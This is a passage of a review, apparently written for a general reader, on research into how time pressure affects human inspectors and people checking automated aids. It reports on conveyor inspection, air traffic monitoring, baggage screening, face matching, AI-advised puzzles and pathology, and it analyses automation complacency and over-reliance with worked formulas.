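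Schlegel and Beneke's own experiment had a similar result. Twelve psychology students looked for flaws in crosses made of letters on a computer screen. Half of the crosses were flawed. The six machine-paced students judged 85% correctly when they saw each cross for half a second, and 90% when they saw it for a second. The six self-paced students judged 94% correctly and took 1.1 seconds per cross on average. When there was only one kind of flaw to look for, the machine-paced students were nearly as accurate with one second per cross as the self-paced students (95% against 96%). With three possible kinds, the machine-paced students judged 86% correctly in one second, while the self-paced students judged 90% to 94% correctly and took between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds. The groups are very small, and the results do not separate misses from false alarms.

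Controlling the pace may also help in itself. Eskew and Riche (1982) tested this by having two people inspect the same items together, for the same length of time, while only one of them controlled the pace. Schlegel and Beneke report that the person in control did better. But the viewing times suited the person who chose them, and the pair might have moved on before the other person had finished with an item they found difficult. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of control from the benefit of having extra time when one needs it.

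Not every experiment finds that pacing reduces accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance*, twelve trained people sorted a simulated product into four quality categories under six conditions that varied the speed and rigidity of the pacing, and they stayed accurate in all six. Even the fastest pace may have left them enough time. The task may also have depended more on classification than on search, in which case Drury's two-stage account would predict a smaller effect.

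Items on a conveyor belt also move, which leaves less time to search them. Embrey reports that the eyes can catch an object moving at up to about 25 to 30 degrees per second in one jump, but need extra corrections at higher speeds. In an experiment by Lion and others (1975), people found more broken patterns on plastic discs when three lanes moved slowly than when one lane moved three times as fast, even though the number of discs per minute was the same. At the Royal Mint, inspectors found faulty coins more easily when the coins lay in a regular arrangement than when they lay at random. Embrey suggests that a random arrangement may take longer to search. If so, the same belt speed can create time pressure with one layout but not another.

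### Long watches and event rate

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as the watch went on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The event rate is the number of things a watcher has to look at per minute, including harmless ones such as the clock's ordinary jumps. In 1964 Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett compared rates of 5 and 30 events a minute and found that people detected far fewer signals at the faster rate.

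A high event rate resembles machine-paced inspection, but the time for each judgement need not be short. Thirty events a minute leaves two seconds for each, which may be ample for a simple signal. The task is difficult because the watcher can hardly look away. A rest that would be harmless at five events a minute could mean missing several at thirty.

Speeding up the events may also make signals a smaller share of them. If 30 signals arrive per hour, 1 event in 10 is a signal at 5 events a minute, but only 1 in 60 is at 30 events a minute. Embrey cites a 1961 finding by Colquhoun that detection depended on this share and not on the number of signals per hour. People who rarely meet a signal become more reluctant to report one. Some of the harm from a fast event rate could therefore come from this change in criterion, which extra time would not necessarily reverse. To isolate the effect of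 time, an experimenter would have to increase signals and harmless events in the same proportion.

Harris (1968) found that inspectors detected a smaller proportion of faults when there were fewer of them. Baker and Schuck later recalculated his results and found no significant difference in sensitivity. Embrey points out that both findings could be right, because inspectors who applied a stricter criterion for reporting a fault would detect fewer faults even if their sensitivity stayed the same.

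*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), conducted in a working factory, found the usual drop in detection when the incoming items were of better quality. The inspectors seemed to be trying to keep the percentage of faulty items that got past them constant. The formula for the best checking time predicts the same outcome, but this doesn't prove that the inspectors were making that calculation. They may simply have had a customary idea of acceptable quality.

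Most experiments contain many more faults than a well-run factory would produce. The fault rate was 18% in the IBM experiment and about 50% in Schlegel and Beneke's. Their detection rates are therefore probably too high for a production line where faults are rare. In some modern production, only about one item in a million is defective. See and colleagues say that human detection becomes ineffective at that rate, so manufacturers instead look for early signs that the process is drifting.

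### Monitoring an automated system

Air traffic controllers face a related problem when a computer warns them of most but not all conflicts between aircraft. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) reports an experiment in which forty students watched a simulated radar screen with sixteen aircraft for two hours. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced these cases, but it failed to announce two actual conflicts for each student, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

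The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid had missed, or 87.5%. The unaided students caught 36 of the same 40, or 90%. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make people less watchful, and they concluded that the results did not support this. But 40 chances per group give only a rough estimate of the aid's effect. By a simple margin-of-error calculation, the aid could have lowered detection by about 16 percentage points or raised it by about 11.

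The aid slowed the students down at first. They took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice its first miss, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without an aid. By the end of the session, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. A conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so even a student who took twice as long as usual could catch it. With a limit of 20 seconds, the early delay would presumably have caused a large difference in misses.

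Fatigue can use up a safety margin in the same way. Students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. All the missed conflicts among the 80 came in the last half-hour. But the students did not become slower at noticing an obvious event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The IBM inspectors, who had to make a decision every few seconds, showed no decline during their half-day sessions. A long watch therefore affects some kinds of checking more than others, and a time limit that is comfortable at the start may be too short by the end.

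Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found that people monitored much less well in a harder task. Twenty-four adults kept a symbol centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in a simulated aircraft and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The automation corrected most of them, and the person had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

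The automation's reliability stayed constant for half of the people, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between those levels every ten minutes for the other half. After the fourth ten-minute block, people in the variable group caught more than 80% of the automation's misses, while detection in the constant group remained low. When the experimenters switched off the automation for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

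Parasuraman and colleagues interpret this as complacency. In their view, when automation behaves consistently, people form a fixed opinion of it early on and stop questioning it. Averaged over people and blocks, the automation was equally reliable in both groups, so the difference can't come from one group having more faults to find. The groups had also performed similarly when they monitored the gauges without automation.

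The comparison with Thackray and Touchstone is harder to interpret because the studies differed in many ways. Thackray and Touchstone's students had 90 seconds per conflict instead of ten, and had been told that backing up the aid was an important part of the task. Parasuraman's participants were told that the automation was imperfect, but also that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel. Reaction times did not differ between the constant and variable groups, which Parasuraman and colleagues took as evidence against a speed-accuracy trade-off. But when someone would have needed more than ten seconds, the result was recorded as a miss with no reaction time, so slower detection could have been missing from the reaction-time data.

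### Competing tasks and lack of time

Merritt and colleagues found that the effect of reliability on complacency depends on other tasks, so complacent people may simply be short of time. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, compared people who did all three flight tasks, people who only monitored the engine gauges, and people who did a simple vigilance task. The automation failed only once.

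People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine faults when they had no automation. More of them noticed a failure in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well in both periods. But the simple vigilance group, which had no competing tasks, also declined. Having too much to do therefore can't explain every late miss, and boredom or fatigue may explain some.

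Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the time explanation. When software took over the joystick task or the fuel task, people who were watching the gauges by hand responded faster. They also seemed to find more faults, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice, at least for monitoring accuracy. It seems that the other tasks had been taking time or attention away from the gauges, and that this mattered less once people became more skilled.

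Lack of time cannot explain why the variable-reliability group monitored so much better than the constant group, since both had the same three tasks and the same ten seconds. The variable group also kept up its performance on the joystick and fuel tasks, so it did not obviously neglect them to monitor better. The constant group probably had time to check the gauges more often but did not expect the checks to be worthwhile.

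In the model of the best checking time, competing tasks and time pressure both increase what people give up for each second of checking, while too much faith in the automation lowers the benefit they expect from it. The model also predicts that people should check a less reliable system more, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the 56% and 87.5% reliability groups. With about six people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

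An experiment could separate lack of time from lack of checking by keeping all three tasks and extending the deadline from ten seconds to thirty. If the constant group then caught most of the faults, it had been checking the gauges, but too seldom to meet the shorter deadline. If it still missed them, more time alone would not help much. Recording where people looked would make the answer clearer.

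### People and machines inspecting together

If people struggle to supervise a machine that does the whole job, it may be better to divide the job between the people and the machine. In a 1983 experiment cited by See and colleagues, Drury and Sinclair tested an automated system for finding defects in jet engine roller bearings. Neither unaided people nor the fully automated system was effective. Hou, Lin and Drury (1993) found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically outperformed any one of them alone.

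One promising arrangement is for the machine to search and the person to decide. See and colleagues consider search the part of inspection least likely to succeed, and Drury's two-stage account suggests that time pressure impairs it most. At IBM, such a machine could have helped most with faults in the circuit pattern, which hurried inspectors nearly always missed but could judge easily once they had seen them.

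The gain from a second check depends on whether the two checks miss different faults. If an inspector misses 23% of faults and a second one misses faults independently at the same rate, only about 5% should get past both. All nine IBM inspectors gave the same verdict on 79% of the chips, which is too much agreement for this calculation to hold. Embrey describes a 1973 experiment by Schlegel and others in which two inspectors achieved roughly the gain expected from combining their individual detection rates, but the items were much easier to inspect than most industrial products. A machine may miss different faults from a person, which would make it more useful than a second inspector, but this needs testing with both checking the same items.

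The items the machine leaves unmarked pose a further difficulty. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 items are faulty, and the machine marks 40 of these along with 60 sound ones. The person can save a great deal of time by concentrating on the 100 marked items. The other 900 contain ten faults, or about 1 in 90. In the earlier cost example, checking was not worthwhile below 1 in 60, so a person who followed the formula would pass all 900 without looking. The person and machine together would then miss at least 20% of the faults, more than the IBM inspectors missed by themselves when they had extra time.

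## Deadline experiments with automated decision aids

Since 2008, several groups have tested whether time pressure makes people follow an automated aid more by giving them an aid and varying how long they have to respond. Most of these experiments used images that people judge in a few seconds. The earliest results suggested that time pressure can help.

### When haste improves the result

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied both the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The claim that time pressure can improve performance appeared a year earlier in a conference paper, *Automation dependency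 and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure improved performance because it made people more likely to follow a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better.

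A short formula makes the effect easier to follow. Let h be a person's accuracy without the aid, r the aid's accuracy, and q the share of disagreements in which the person gives way to the aid. If there are only two possible answers, and the person gives way equally often whether the aid is right or wrong, then:

final accuracy = h + q(r − h)

Advice moves a person's accuracy a fraction q of the way from its unaided level to the aid's. In the invented example below, time pressure lowers the person's unaided accuracy from 80% to 70% but raises q from 30% to 90%. The last column assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are as easy for the person to judge as any others.

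| Aid's accuracy | Time | Final accuracy | Aid's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Ample | 84.5% | 56% |
| 95% | Short | 92.5% | 7% |
| 60% | Ample | 74% | 56% |
| 60% | Short | 61% | 7% |

In the example, as in the drone experiment, hurrying helps when the aid is good and hurts when it is poor. But with either aid, the person catches far fewer of its errors when hurrying.

Rice and colleagues see their results as a possible way to stop people relying too little on highly reliable aids. But in the example, the hurried person with the good aid reaches 92.5% accuracy, while the aid alone would reach 95%. An employer who cared only about total accuracy would therefore do better to remove the person. An employer who wants someone to catch the aid's errors would lose most of that protection by hurrying that person. The gain from time pressure matters most where a rule requires a person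 to make the final decision and the aid's errors do no more harm than the person's own.

Under the formula, final accuracy always lies between the person's accuracy and the aid's. To outperform an aid that is more accurate than they are, people must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. If Rice and Keller's hurried participants outperformed the aid, and not just by chance, they must still have been recognising some of its errors.

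Habits formed under time pressure can also persist after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some had little time in both sessions, some had ample time in both, and the rest had little time in one and ample time in the other. Students who began under time pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not they still had to hurry. They had learned that following the aid worked well, and they kept following it even when they had time to overrule it. Someone who learns to trust a tool during a busy period might therefore keep accepting its output when work is quieter, which would be harmful if the tool had become less reliable.

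Tunstall and Rice varied both the difficulty of the search and the time allowed, and found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. This fits the formula, since people who easily find targets are nearly as accurate as the aid and so gain little by deferring to it.

### Luggage and medical images

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, at the Technical University of Berlin, found no such benefit. They gave one group of baggage screeners five seconds per bag and another group ten. If the hurried group had relied more on the aid, it should have changed their results more than the other group's, but the aid's effect did not differ significantly between the groups on any measure.

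Overall accuracy was a weak test of this, because hurried people would have gained only about one percentage point by following the aid on every bag. The criterion was a better test. Nearly all of the aid's errors were false alarms, so anyone who followed it more closely would have called more bags dangerous. People did call more bags dangerous with the aid (the criterion fell from −0.101 to −0.204), but the shift was not detectably larger in the hurried group.

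The ten-second group judged bags better than the aid did. Across both groups, accuracy was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people were reasonable not to depend much on the aid.

If a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary search, the hurried screeners relied on the aid too little, even though relying on it more would have barely improved their overall accuracy. The aid missed only 1 weapon in 30, while the hurried group missed about 15%. However, the aid also stopped 27% of the harmless bags, compared with about 18% for the hurried group.

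Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, reported two other baggage experiments, which differed in when people saw the aid's advice. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, people saw the advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure made them less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the other, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and gave a final answer, and time pressure reduced accuracy only for people without an aid.

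One possible reason is that people who see the advice first let it influence how they search, so they have less evidence of their own to weigh against it. People who look first can use the advice to make up for what they didn't have time to see. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences might have contributed. Haste did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

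In two later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure lowered people's sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. This held whether the time limit changed from one image to the next or only between blocks of images.

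People also searched less of the image when they were in a hurry and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. The steady results also support this interpretation. If time pressure lowers people's unaided accuracy from 85% to 75%, but an aid that is right 95% of the time keeps their final accuracy at 90%, then by the formula they must have gone from deferring to the aid in half of all disagreements to deferring in three-quarters, and would be catching fewer of its errors.

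But people's sensitivity was always lower than that of the aid alone, so they were not simply copying it. They overruled it often enough to do worse than if they had always followed it.

### Matching faces

The most detailed evidence on people's own judgements comes from an experiment with simulated facial recognition. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people online whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for two seconds, 26 for five seconds and 26 for ten. Without a time limit, people typically take five or six seconds to decide.

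After the photographs disappeared, participants gave a first answer and said how confident they were. They then saw the aid's answer and gave a final answer. The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the experimenters told participants so. It made two mistakes at each viewing time, one on a matching pair and one on a mismatched pair.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
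| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Gap between person and aid closed | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Right first answers lost when the aid was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

The first row is calculated from averages that Hua and colleagues published, and the fourth by applying the formula to the first two rows. The aid raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points when people had two seconds and by 12.2 points when they had ten, and the difference between these gains was significant. People also changed their answers more often when they had less time.

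But this doesn't necessarily mean that haste made people more willing to defer. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people's first answers were worse, so they disagreed with the aid more often and had more chances to change their minds. At every viewing time, the advice closed about half the gap between people's own accuracy and the aid's. Hurried people gained more mainly because their gap was larger. The formula assumes that people give way equally often to right and wrong advice. Without that assumption, the published figures suggest that people gave way in about 49% of disagreements with two seconds of viewing time, 50% with five and 45% with ten, so haste may have made them slightly more willing to defer.

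When the aid was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every viewing time. Hua and colleagues had expected a larger drop under time pressure, but the difference was not significant. The significance test compared falls in percentage points, while the last row of the table gives each fall as a share of the right first answers, which makes the difference look larger. If hurried people begin with 43 right answers in 100 and lose 19, while unhurried people begin with 54 and lose 17, the falls are almost the same but the shares are 44% and 31%. The published results imply figures close to these.

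In this example, hurried people end up right on 24 of the aid's 100 errors and unhurried people on 37. Haste therefore lets more of the aid's errors through, even if the advice misleads hurried people no more than others. The experiment supports this, since accuracy on the pairs the aid got wrong, averaged over first and final answers, fell significantly as viewing time got shorter. The lack of a significant increase in the number of errors people adopted from the aid therefore doesn't show that haste is harmless to oversight.

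Whether people switched to the aid's answer depended more on their confidence in their first answer than on whether the aid was right. When they had called that answer a guess, they switched on 30% of the pairs the aid got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they had said "definitely", they switched on 6.7% of both.

People weren't very good at judging when to overrule the aid. The published counts imply that when they stuck with their own answer over the aid's, they were right only about 10% to 16% of the time. They knew how accurate the aid was but still overruled it far too often to match its accuracy. Telling people an aid's accuracy may therefore not be enough to fix the under-reliance that Rice and colleagues had hoped to fix with time pressure.

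The pairs the aid got wrong were also harder than average for people. The facial recognition software behind the simulation had judged every pair correctly, so Hua and colleagues chose six of the pairs it was least certain about and reversed its answers. People's first answers were right on somewhere between 39% and 57% of these, compared with 65% overall. This choice makes the experiment more realistic, because real software is likely to make mistakes on such borderline pairs.

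In other ways, the experiment was less like checking on the job. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, and they had unlimited time to answer. The experiment therefore tested how people weigh advice against their memory of what they saw. A passport officer who disagrees with a machine can look again if there is time. Reported targets at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, and a queue might discourage a second look.

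Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces. The results were in the same direction but not significant, despite a large sample. They attribute this to unexpectedly accurate first answers, which left the aid little to improve. This explanation is reasonable and agrees with Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy targets. Still, the significant result came from a second attempt with a task chosen to be harder, so an independent replication would be valuable.

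### Planning missile strikes

In all of these tasks, people judged whether a target was present or whether two faces matched. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions and could press a button to have a computer produce a complete plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the strict rules, such as using the right warhead, but was usually not the best possible.

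Each participant worked through two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving ninety seconds to plan again. The odds of using the computer more often were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequences of actions people used to build them differed significantly between the scenarios.

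Boussemart and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased the use of automation. But the new orders also gave people a second plan to make, and so another reason to press the button. People behaved similarly in both scenarios for the first three and a half minutes, which suggests that the scenarios were equally difficult at the start but doesn't separate the effect of haste from the effect of planning twice. To separate them, the experimenters would have needed a scenario in which the orders changed and people had ample time to respond.

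Interviews afterwards suggested that time pressure can also keep people from using an aid. Several participants said they should have used the computer after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some refused to use it at all because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The best plan under time pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved the assignment of a pair of missiles.

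Requesting a plan is different from accepting a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure made people miss the computer's mistakes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft came closer to testing this by having people accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

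### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the effects on overall accuracy, reliance and missed errors are considered separately. A dash in the table means that the main results do not address the question.

| Experiment | Did haste lower overall accuracy? | Did people follow the aid more? | Did they miss more of its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, drone targets | It raised it with a good aid and lowered it with a poor one | Yes | – |
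| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | Yes | No sign of it | – |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | Yes, unless advice followed the person's own inspection | – | – |
| Rieger and Manzey, medical images | Only without the aid | Probably, as they searched less | – |
| Hua and colleagues, faces | Yes, but less with the aid | They changed more answers, mainly because their first ones were worse | Yes, mainly for the same reason |
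| Boussemart and colleagues, strike planning | No significant change | They called on it more often | – |

The remaining conflict is mostly between the American drone experiments and the Berlin luggage experiments. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own five-second limit was not extreme, since the hurried group took an average of only 2.5 seconds to answer correctly on bags with a weapon. People who have seen almost nothing have little reason to disagree with an aid, but they may still trust their own eyes if they get half the time they would like. If so, reliance might rise sharply below some time limit and hardly change above it, and experiments on either side of that limit would produce different results.

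Whether time pressure appears to help also depends on how accurate the aid is compared with the person. The 85% aid in the luggage experiment was about as accurate as the hurried screeners, so relying on it more could not have raised their accuracy much. The facial recognition aid was almost 30 percentage points more accurate than people who had two seconds, so the same willingness to defer produced a large gain. A difficult task can have the same effect as a better aid, because it lowers the accuracy that people can reach by themselves.

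Whether people saw the advice before or after looking probably also explains some of the difference. In the second luggage experiment by Rieger and Manzey and in the face-matching experiment, people looked first, and the advice removed or reduced the harm from time pressure. But in the medical-image experiments, people searched less when they had the aid, which suggests that they saw its advice before or during the search. The aid still protected their results, so order can't be the whole explanation. In the drift-diffusion example, advice that acts as a head start makes hurried people rely much more on the aid, but the luggage experiments in which advice came first give little support to this.

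Carry-over between conditions may have hidden part of the effect of time pressure in some experiments. Hua and colleagues tested each person at all three speeds, and Rieger and Manzey tested each person at two. If people who start in a hurry keep complying with the aid when they have more time, as the students with the 95% aid did, comparing the same person's fast and slow answers will understate how much time pressure increases reliance. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey avoided this problem by assigning each person to a single time limit, but they found no increase in reliance.

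None of these experiments is large enough to measure precisely how haste affects the detection of an aid's errors. In the luggage experiment, the hurried group had only 42 chances in total to catch a weapon that the aid had passed, and the unhurried group had 48. If people caught about 80% of them, chance alone could produce a difference of 17 percentage points between the groups. These errors also came near the end of each block of 60 bags, after people had seen the aid correctly pass dozens of harmless bags, so tiredness or growing trust might have affected detection.

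The face-matching experiment had more participants, but it could show whether people give up right answers only when their first answer was right and the aid was wrong. People gave roughly 110 such answers with two seconds of viewing and 140 with ten. An experimenter would need about 210 at each viewing time to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between giving up 44% and 31% of them, even if every answer came from a different person. Each person gave only about one such answer per block of 26 pairs, so the experiment would have needed nearly twice as many people or pairs. If the aid had been right 99% of the time, the experiment would have needed almost eight times that many pairs.

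## Experiments with AI advice under time limits, among lay people and professionals

Most of the aids in the deadline experiments gave a one-word verdict on an image. AI advice often comes with a reason, which people can check if they have time. Several newer experiments have set time limits on tasks with AI advice, some with members of the public and others with pathologists or military officers.

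### Puzzles with and without a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, the screen showed symptoms and a set of rules for working out which of five medicines would treat them. Two medicines worked, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored a full point for the better medicine, half a point for the other and nothing for the rest.

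The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, the second-best for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. It gave a reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, and others had no AI.

Hurried participants saw two clocks. One counted down the shift, and the other timed each alien against a recommended 60 seconds, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. Nothing happened if they took longer. Participants without clocks also had some reason to hurry, since their shifts were equally long and they too were supposed to treat as many aliens as possible, so the clocks mainly added a feeling that time was short.

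In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift. In the table, "poor advice" means a recommendation of the second-best medicine or a wrong one.

| AI advice | Clocks | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
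| Shown after a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The clocks lowered the score by 15 points for people without AI, but by only 3 points for people with it. However, people who saw the advice with the puzzle agreed with the poor advice 18 percentage points more often when they were timed, a statistically significant increase. This barely affected the score because the advice was poor on only 40% of puzzles, so the increase changed about 7 answers in 100, and some of those still earned half a point.

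The clocks also made people see more puzzles. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice with the puzzle would treat about 16 aliens per shift without clocks and 29 with them. They would agree with poor advice about 2.6 times without clocks and 6.9 times with them. A hospital that rushed its staff this way would treat more patients at nearly the same average quality, but its staff would accept more than twice as many bad recommendations.

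Some of this agreement was probably coincidence, because a person working alone can also find the second-best medicine and stop looking, presumably more often when hurried. Agreement rose by 8 points among those who answered first. Even if that whole rise was coincidental, and coincidence added as much when people saw the advice with the puzzle, the early advice would still account for about 10 of the 18 points. A better test would compare how often people without AI chose the medicine that the AI would have recommended.

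Swaroop and colleagues attribute the increase to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it with effort. Someone in a hurry stops adjusting sooner. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people with more time moved further from the AI's prediction and drew more on their own knowledge.

### Habits and individual differences

The first experiment, with 159 people, produced a weaker result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle agreed with poor advice 51% of the time without clocks and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference.

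The reason seems to be that people who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after the clocks were removed. In their shifts without clocks, participants who saw the advice with the puzzle took an average of 48 seconds per alien. In the larger experiment, people who had never seen a clock took 76 seconds. The experiments had different participants and shift lengths, so the comparison is rough. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that students who learned to comply with an aid under time pressure kept complying when they had more time. That habit did little harm because their aid was right 95% of the time, whereas the AI in these experiments gave the best answer only 60% of the time.

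People also differed consistently in how much poor advice they accepted. In the larger experiment, those who accepted more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without clocks. They also worked faster. (Swaroop and colleagues give correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 for this, which could not be significant with about 140 people, so the figures may be regression slopes.) Personality questionnaires hardly predicted who would accept more poor advice.

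In the first experiment, people's behaviour in the opening shift predicted who would accept more poor advice later only when that shift had clocks. Just 41 people started without clocks, so this difference may be due to chance. If the difference holds up, an employer would have to observe reviewers during a busy week to find out which of them defer too much in busy weeks.

Participants who accepted poor advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The others did not score significantly higher than the AI when they had clocks. This comparison is partly circular, because accepting poor advice lowers the score. However, Swaroop and colleagues found much the same pattern when they grouped people by how often they accepted poor advice in the first half of the shift and compared their scores in the second half.

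Another group received a random mixture of no advice, advice with the puzzle and advice after a first answer. Without clocks, its members accepted more of the poor advice that came with the puzzle than people who always received advice that way, perhaps because they valued advice more when it was scarce. This difference disappeared when there were clocks, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance so much that scarcity could add little.

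### Hotel reviews and unreliable advice

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, little better than guessing. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The experimenters chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

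Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but in the timed condition they had to answer within 30 seconds to get the money. They took about 30 seconds per review without the limit and about 20 seconds with it. Some margin was sensible, since anyone who averaged 30 seconds would have exceeded the limit on many reviews. But the limit led people to cut their usual time by a third, although much of the time they cut was still available.

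About a third of the participants also saw a short explanation of the AI's verdict, written by ChatGPT. In this group, time pressure made people significantly less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. It also made them less likely to switch when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Another third saw the review with influential words highlighted. Both rates fell under time pressure in that group too, but not significantly.

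Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, but these people got worse at distinguishing its right advice from its wrong advice. If they had simply deferred more often, they would have accepted more of both. In the terms of signal detection theory, this resembles a loss of sensitivity more than a change of criterion.

This may be because of how the experimenters produced the explanations. They had ChatGPT justify each of the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, in fewer than 50 words. Without time pressure, people who saw these explanations made better use of the advice, perhaps because the justifications for wrong verdicts were less convincing. Someone who only skims the text could easily miss that difference.

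Overall accuracy could show little of this. If people are right 55% of the time and the AI 50%, even someone who always followed the AI would lose only about five percentage points. How often people kept a right answer despite wrong advice is more informative, but it is also limited, because each person judged only four reviews with wrong advice in each condition and was right at first on about half of them. The ChatGPT group therefore had roughly 200 chances per condition to keep a right answer.

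In a third condition, participants had no time limit but lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed, probably because they didn't know what to look for.

### Which part of the decision is rushed

In both of these experiments, the time limits affected people before and after they formed a first answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied these two periods separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. They limited either the time participants had to look at a problem before giving a first answer or the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. People with less time to reconsider usually followed the AI less, and participants overall tended to keep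 their first answers.

This may be because changing an answer takes time. People who run out of time keep the answer they already have, which is their own if they answered first and may be the AI's if they saw its advice first. That would also explain why time pressure increased agreement with the AI more when Swaroop's participants saw the advice with the puzzle.

The hotel-review experiment doesn't fit as well, because participants answered first, but hurried people in the ChatGPT group still gave up more of their right answers. Perhaps they had little confidence in their first answers because these were nearly guesses. Participants who had worked through an alien's rules would have had more reason to keep theirs.

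Time limits can therefore have opposite effects depending on which part of a job they restrict. A doctor who has already examined a scan may ignore good advice from an AI if given only five seconds to consider it. But if the AI's opinion is on the scan from the start and the doctor has five seconds for the whole task, the doctor may accept bad advice.

### Pathologists under a countdown

Some genetic tests work only if enough of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually estimate the share of tumour cells by eye. If they overestimate it in a sample below the threshold, the laboratory may run the test anyway and miss a mutation.

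In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that detected cells accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

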